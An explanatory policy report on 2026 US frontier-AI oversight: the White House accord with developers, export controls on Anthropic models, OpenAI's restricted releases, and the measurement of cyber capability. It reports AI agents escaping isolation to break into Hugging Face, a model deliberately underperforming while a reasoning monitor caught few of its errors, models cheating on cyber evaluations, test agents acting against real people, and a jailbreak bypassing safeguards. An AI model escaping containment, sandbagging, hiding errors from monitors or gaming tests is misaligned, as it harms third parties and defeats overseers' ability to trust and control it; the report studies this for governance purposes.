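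The other document was the accord with industry. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though the White House also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, besides Trump, were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX

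Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Nvidia's presence is a little surprising, since it is best known for making the chips the others use to train their models.

The companies promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that problems get fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and oversee the response.

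Much of this was not new. The companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The external audit is the most substantial addition, because no law in force at the time required frontier developers to have one. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028.

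### Which of the promises concern hacking?

Most of the accord is about AI safety in general rather than hacking. The table separates the two kinds of request.

| What developers are to do | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the government to assess a model's hacking skill | June order | Cyber only |
| Give the government up to 30 days of early access | June order | Cyber only |
| Choose early recipients jointly with the government | June order | Cyber only |
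| Ensure that models do not hack in unintended ways | September accord | Cyber only |
| Monitor capabilities and alignment | September accord | General; names cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Set up an internal team to check the controls | September accord | General |
| Bring in an external auditor or evaluator | September accord | General |
| Have a board committee oversee the work | September accord | General |

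The accord's only purely cyber promise is to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The promise applies no matter how small the harm. A company would break it if an agent escaped from a test and read a single file on a stranger's server, whereas California, New York and Illinois would not require a report of a loss of control unless somebody was hurt. The word "ensure" also commits the company to a result, while most safety frameworks commit it to a process.

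"Unintended" is harder to interpret, because the accord doesn't specify whose intention counts. The word sensibly leaves room for authorised security testing, in which a model is supposed to break into something, but a thief who asks a model to break into a bank also intends the result. The most natural reading is that the promise covers agents that do what neither their developer nor their user wanted, and that criminal misuse falls under the general promise to monitor cyber risks. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reads the document more broadly, as asking companies for systems that can block models from launching cyberattacks.

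The accord's monitoring applies during training, a stage the June order barely touches, so it covers models that the developer has not released and may never release. The two documents complement each other because the government's early access is meant to give defenders a head start on a new product, while the company's own controls are intended to prevent accidents in the laboratory.

Neither document includes a duty for developers to protect their model weights from theft, although the order's opening section mentions protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. The four layers of the accord include no promise to tell the government or the victim when a model breaks into a system. A company could discover an intrusion, report it to its board, fix the cause and tell no one outside the company without breaking any promise in the four layers.

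### Can anyone enforce the accord?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The accord suggests only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. On the day he signed it, Trump also promised that the government would not restrict AI development.

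When asked at a press conference about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be the obvious agency to act if a company falsely claimed to have been audited. The commission still has that power, but Trump's answer gave little sign that the White House wants the commission to use it.

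State law may offer another way to enforce the accord. If a large developer copied its accord promises into its published safety framework, SB 53 would make them binding in California. A company that falsely told the public it had met the accord might also face a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, one of the laws the state is using against OpenAI. Both depend on what companies choose to publish. The accord alone wouldn't give someone injured by a runaway agent a right to sue.

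In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Rugaber and colleagues report that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

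The Hugging Face intrusion supports the sceptics' doubts about the promise of "robust internal controls". According to Deutscher, OpenAI already had a mechanism meant to isolate the model from the web, and the model bypassed it. OpenAI would presumably have called that mechanism robust before the intrusion. The case for the outside auditor and the board committee is stronger. An outsider paid to attack the isolation might have found the flaw first. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model security months before the intrusion and that the company had ignored them. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team would give staff another place to take such warnings, though its members would still have to act on them.

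### The Super Intelligence Force and the auditor deadline

The accord had no dates. Soon after the signing, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

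The task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its board committee. These pledges remain voluntary.

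Companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, which is awkward because auditors need standards to audit against. An auditor could use January to study the company's systems and criticise the draft standards, but a less scrupulous one could help write the standards and then certify that the company meets them.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict of interest. The accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how an assessor should handle conflicts. A company could therefore agree on a narrow scope with a friendly firm, leave out the worst risks and receive a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them. The gap is still real, and Illinois's rules on auditors' independence and access show that a legislature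 can close part of it in a few lines.

The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" also matters. Desai explains that people with a background in assurance know how to examine a company's controls and the evidence for them, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attacks work. A company needs both for the promise about hacking. An auditor could confirm that engineers followed every step of the containment procedure, but the model could still escape in a way the procedure didn't cover. The accord lets a company choose either, and the December pledge mentions only an auditor.

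Shared standards may come later. The White House expects the companies' representatives to meet regularly and agree on best practices, and some private standards already exist. Desai points to a new service that combines SOC 2, an established audit of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Repeated testing is more useful than a single annual certificate for models that change every few months.

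The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share them with the government or the public.

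## Is the federal review voluntary in practice?

A developer that skips the review under Executive Order 14409 breaks no law, but it takes a risk. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what Americans may send abroad, in a way that took two Anthropic models off the market worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back most of its next launch at the White House's request. In July, the head of the export control agency told Congress that companies now know the agency has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the order's procedure.

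### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model, and the less restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. The government then learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

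Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg (2026), which saw a copy of the letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

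Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic objected that he gave no specifics. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block.

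The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic later tested the technique in Amazon's report on weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit Fable had written.

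Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, this jailbreak gave a foreign spy nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. That doesn't rule out a broader workaround of the kind Fox Business describes.

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick dropped its licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, which was possible because so few had the model. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

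Lutnick attached conditions, and DW lists three that Anthropic had agreed to: looking for and addressing security risks, cooperating with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that he also reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic separately pledged to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The June order invites every developer to do something similar, but Anthropic now has to consider whether declining would bring the controls back.

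### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

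On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says only that the company had "shared" the participants with the government. But Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

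CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the talks, that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official disputed the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

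The official was legally right, because OpenAI had received a request and could have launched without breaking any rule. But Fable was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the preview, and OpenAI defended the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability". That explanation makes most sense if the company expected that refusing would delay the release longer. OpenAI also said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune (2026).

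GPT-6 Astra, the company's next major model, was released with less difficulty. OpenAI slowed the model's development in August under its own safety framework, after internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration of the delay voluntarily. The government reviewed the finished model, and OpenAI released it on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, then to paying customers within days. Altman called the review voluntary in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), then added, "But we of course did it."

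Astra is some evidence that a developer will delay a dangerous model without pressure from the federal government. It is weaker evidence that the review itself is free of pressure, because by September every developer knew what had happened to Fable.

### How can Commerce stop a model?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment.

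BIS has used these letters fairly often for computer chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letters typically cover specific buyers, and a public rule often follows. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skill gives some factual basis for using the second power, but knows of no precedent for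 using it against people of every nationality. Used that way, it covers people with no obvious connection to a military intelligence service such as Russia's, for example a Canadian accountant who uses Fable for spreadsheets.

It is also unclear whether using a model from abroad involves an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office copies the weights of Mythos, that is probably an export to France, because the weights are the technology itself. But when a student in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the student receives only an answer.

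Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling the student's exchange a release of technology is "a considerable stretch". BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. Three of its advisory opinions on remote access, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support this view and were still on its website when it restricted Fable. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

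Commerce could reply that access to a model reveals the technology behind it. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay responds that an engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover the finished program.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. A working exploit that Fable wrote for a foreign user might therefore be an export. This argument could justify banning harmless uses, such as work on spreadsheets, only if Anthropic's safeguards are too weak to block dangerous answers, which the two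 sides dispute.

Other powers are no better suited. The sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology targets imports. The Biden administration created a control on model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that control. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a new control with technical thresholds, which would at least let every developer know which models it covers.

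A developer that could verify its users' nationality could probably keep selling a model to Americans while an export-control letter was in force. Anthropic's models became unavailable in the United States because the company lacked such checks. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. Once an open-weight model's weights were public, that exception would fit it much better than it fits Fable.

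### What can a company do about a letter?

A company can apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Suing is difficult because the 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to argue instead that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

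One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the directive on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued, among other claims, that the directive went beyond the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether Commerce had the authority it claimed.

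The same thing could easily happen again. The controls disrupted Anthropic's customers but lasted only 18 days, much too short a time for a court to reach a judgment. If Commerce lifts each control before a judge rules on it, the courts may never properly test its legal theory.

### The argument that this is licensing

Think tanks on the right and the left describe the result as a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI's preview began. It argues that the order really established an involuntary preapproval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, made a similar complaint to Politico, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

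The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that the review is not voluntary in practice, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But it argues that officials now set the standards for powerful models, decide who gets early access and influence when the public gets them, and that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to anyone who refuses. Its author, Adam Conner, used the same label on the legal site Lawfare in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), so the two articles represent one person's opinion. Rozenshtein, who also writes for Lawfare, is more cautious. He calls the export letter a "kill switch" and treats licensing as a question that Congress still has to settle.

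The order's clause against mandatory licensing does not answer the critics, because it limits only section 3 and Lutnick relied on export law. He did not violate the order, and the clause does not protect developers from another letter. Just Security argued in a separate article that courts would immediately block a licensing system with no plausible basis in statute. But Commerce could cite export law, and the controls ended before a court could assess that basis.

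The administration's statements conflict. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission said none was needed. A week earlier, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, went further before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that does not follow the process in the June order, and that companies now know this (S&P Global (2026)). This is the critics' best evidence, because the official who oversees export controls directly linked those controls to a review that the order calls voluntary.

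Even so, developers may legally release a model without approval and find out afterwards whether officials object, so "licensing" is not quite the right word. Developers whose models are poor at hacking can ignore the procedure. For the handful of companies at the frontier, the review is voluntary in law, but refusing it would be a serious commercial risk.

Cooperating with the government doesn't remove that risk. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but Lutnick still sent his letter three days after the release. Licensing would at least give a company written permission to sell its product. The current arrangement can impose much of the same delay without that assurance.

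This may explain why the companies object less to oversight than to how it works. Anthropic and OpenAI pushed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a written process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic even supports letting the government block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts. Established companies can also afford such a procedure more easily than small rivals, so their support is partly self-interested.

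### Authority, secrecy and favouritism

The Center for American Progress objects that Trump took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. Officials didn't need that authority for GPT-5.6, because they can ask a company for something without a statute. For Fable, Lutnick cited a statute, and Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Even if the statute gives him authority, Lutnick still has to follow the right procedure. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked him whether his department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. His answer doesn't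 settle whether an interim control on an emerging technology needs that review.

Secrecy is a separate complaint. The Commerce Department did not publish Lutnick's letter. Anthropic disclosed the letter's demands the day it arrived, and the legal grounds became public days later, when journalists obtained a copy. The White House had still not published its August review framework by 13 October, when Conner's Lawfare article appeared. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right has asked for the framework to be published.

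Officials have good reason to keep some of this private, because a public description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. But this doesn't justify withholding the details from Anthropic, which had to fix the problem. Attackers also wouldn't gain anything from knowing who decides when a control ends or what criteria they use. The four House members asked for that information and offered to hear it in a classified meeting.

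The suspicion of favouritism comes mostly from Anthropic's history with the administration. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. When Anthropic's lawsuit reached a federal judge, the judge called the government's record justifying those measures "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). After the June letter, Hegseth publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities.

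Kessler replied that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Later events give him some support. Officials also restrained OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with them, and Sacks said soon after the letter that the administration wanted Fable back on sale as soon as possible. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to ruin Anthropic. Still, Commerce has published no evaluation that would explain why Anthropic received a binding order with threats of prosecution while OpenAI received a request.

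Officials could also show favouritism in choosing early recipients. The Center for American Progress imagines them naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But while the selection criteria remain secret, a company or campaign left off the list cannot tell whether officials excluded it for security or political reasons.

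## Can cyber capability be measured well enough to trigger a legal duty?

A rule that covers only cyber-capable models needs a trigger, a fact about a model that determines whether the rule applies. Lawmakers and officials have used training computation, measured hacking ability and the developer's own judgement as triggers. Evaluators can now measure hacking ability well enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but they are much worse at identifying the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A threshold that made sense in April 2026 could also be out of date by December.

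### Three triggers

The four US state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A developer can work out the figure before training starts, an auditor can check it against records, and nobody has to run a dangerous test. But models above the threshold can differ greatly in hacking skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are very probably both above it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the British government's hardest hacking test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. The figure also leaves out factors after training, such as how long a user lets the model work and which tools it has.

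Executive Order 14409 uses measured capability, through the NSA director's classified threshold, so its weaknesses are those of the tests themselves.

Under company safety frameworks, which California makes binding on large developers, the developer's own judgement triggers the duty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two ways for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level. The model can, without human help, build working exploits for zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. (A hardened system has extra protections against attack.) Neither condition includes a score, so OpenAI's staff had to weigh the evidence and decide.

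The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI's experts told the model to compromise a widely used browser and gave it no ideas for how to do so. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. But *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited that result and the word "many" to justify a lower rating, but it chose the higher one, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

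That counts in OpenAI's favour, but a duty that depends on such a choice will be weakest for the developers least willing to make it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also tells developers to weigh a model's benefits to defenders. The advice is reasonable, and it gives a company another reason to go ahead.

Developers have already made opposite release decisions about models with similar scores. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

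### What the 2026 evaluations measured

The most informative public results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that evaluators build for a model to attack. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

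The institute then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

Two other publications cover the months between. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on a later version of Mythos Preview. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a Chinese open-weight model that the institute tested jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart.

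| Model | Range | Reported in 2026 | Successful attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | April | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | May | 6 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | May | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | July | 1 of 10 | NIST |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | December | None | AI Security Institute |
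| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | December | 12 of 12 | Thesis9 |

The Zero Energy result should be discounted somewhat, because a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and no security team was watching the network. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which makes the test suitable for judging what someone who stole the weights could do, but not for judging the version on public sale.

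Irregular's FrontierCyber test has 226 challenges on real software and hardware rather than simulated networks, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven challenges in the top "Elite" class.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges Irregular had predicted to be easy and 17% of those it had predicted to be hard. Astra also did better on the hard group (39%) than on the medium one (30%). Human experts evidently can't predict very well what will be difficult for a model, and that is a problem for any rule that would cover models able to do "hard" or "expert-level" hacking.

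### Why one model gets different scores

The second of two versions named Mythos Preview had double the first's success rate on The Last Ones. A regulator that tested and cleared the first version would have had to test again within weeks. The institute's score for Mythos Preview on its expert-level tasks also changed, from 73% in April to 68.6% in the later comparison with GPT-5.5. The difference is small, but a legal threshold of 70% would fall between the two scores.

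The budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, matters far more. Evaluators cap how many a model may use. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. No model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the budget without levelling off.

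A capability threshold means little unless it states a budget, and there is no obvious budget to choose. At $50 a run, a criminal with $5,000 could try Zero Energy a hundred times. An intelligence service could spend thousands of times more on a single target.

Supporting software can matter as much as the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without such software against a defended company network. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. The firm then gave Sonnet 5 a harness, a program that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, and Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos.

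Booz Allen released a product for stopping AI attacks alongside the report, so the company benefits if such attacks look easy. Still, the result is a problem for a rule that applies to models. A regulator testing Sonnet 5 without a harness would have passed it, and someone unconnected to the developer could build the harness that makes it dangerous after the release. Testing with the best available harness helps, but the score then depends partly on the skill of the tester's engineers.

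A model can also distort its own score. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. An automated monitor reading Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to do this on its own. Models can also raise their scores by cheating, and the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that evaluators found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

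### Tests that wear out

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. Because of saturation, OpenAI retired two tests it had used for its lower "High" threshold. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), David Slater, whose company Armadin sells AI attack testing, said the company had found public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025.

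Scores on ExploitBench also reached the maximum over one summer. The benchmark asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. In July, the leading models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41, according to NIST. In September, Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest effort setting.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded. OpenAI also suspects that some of the material was in Astra's training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

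Saturation is less of a problem for a single legal threshold than for a scale. A model that gets full marks has certainly passed the threshold, but the test can't show by how much. A law with stricter duties at each higher level would therefore need a steady supply of new tests. These are slow to build, and the institute's hardest range was useful for only one round of testing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

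Testing can also stop. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most work could resume. If a law had required a government test before release, developers might have spent those weeks waiting or released their models without the test.

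### The same ability, months later and cheaper

A threshold identifies the first model to reach a level of skill, but others follow. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Prices also fall. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made much less progress.

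Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It succeeded in only one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It never gained full control on ExploitBench. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

If a regulator keeps the threshold where it is, it will soon cover many models, including cheap ones from developers abroad whose weights are already public. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances will exempt models that can do exactly what alarmed governments in April. In both cases, restricting the first model gives defenders only some extra months.

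### From a score to a harm

None of these scores is an estimate of damage. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and shut off access, but The Last Ones has no such staff. Results from Irregular's smaller challenges suggest that this difference matters. Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws and in simulated network attacks, but it barely improved at evasion, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

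In Booz Allen's tests, every model did well at finding a flaw that the firm had planted, but all nine frontier models it tried scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Booz Allen also reports that Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it, and doesn't reconcile this with the zero scores. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that a real discovery is hard to turn into a repeatable score because it depends on timing, tools, the operator's setup and luck. Even a real flaw may be in code that an attacker can't reach.

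Tests do not always exaggerate what a model can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, and Astra defeated the official release of a real browser. A test range without defenders inflates a model's score and a tight token budget lowers it, and nobody knows how these errors balance. A score is therefore good enough to trigger duties that impose little burden if the score is wrong, such as further testing or tighter security for the weights, but it is a weak basis for forbidding a release.

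### Should the government's benchmark stay secret?

Models can solve public tests by recalling or looking up published answers. Astra's recall of a published exploit is one example. CAISI found others in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, where GPT-5 solved tasks three times by finding the answers online, according to NIST. Some tests would also be dangerous to publish. OpenAI has an internal set of 22 challenges, 21 of which depend on zero-days that the makers of the affected software may not yet have fixed. Any realistic government benchmark would contain similar material.

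However, secret tests can contain mistakes that nobody outside will catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. Even good evaluators make errors. OpenAI found that the automatic grader of SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark, could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer. If the grader had been classified, a developer whose model it misjudged might never have learned why.

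The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they would check.

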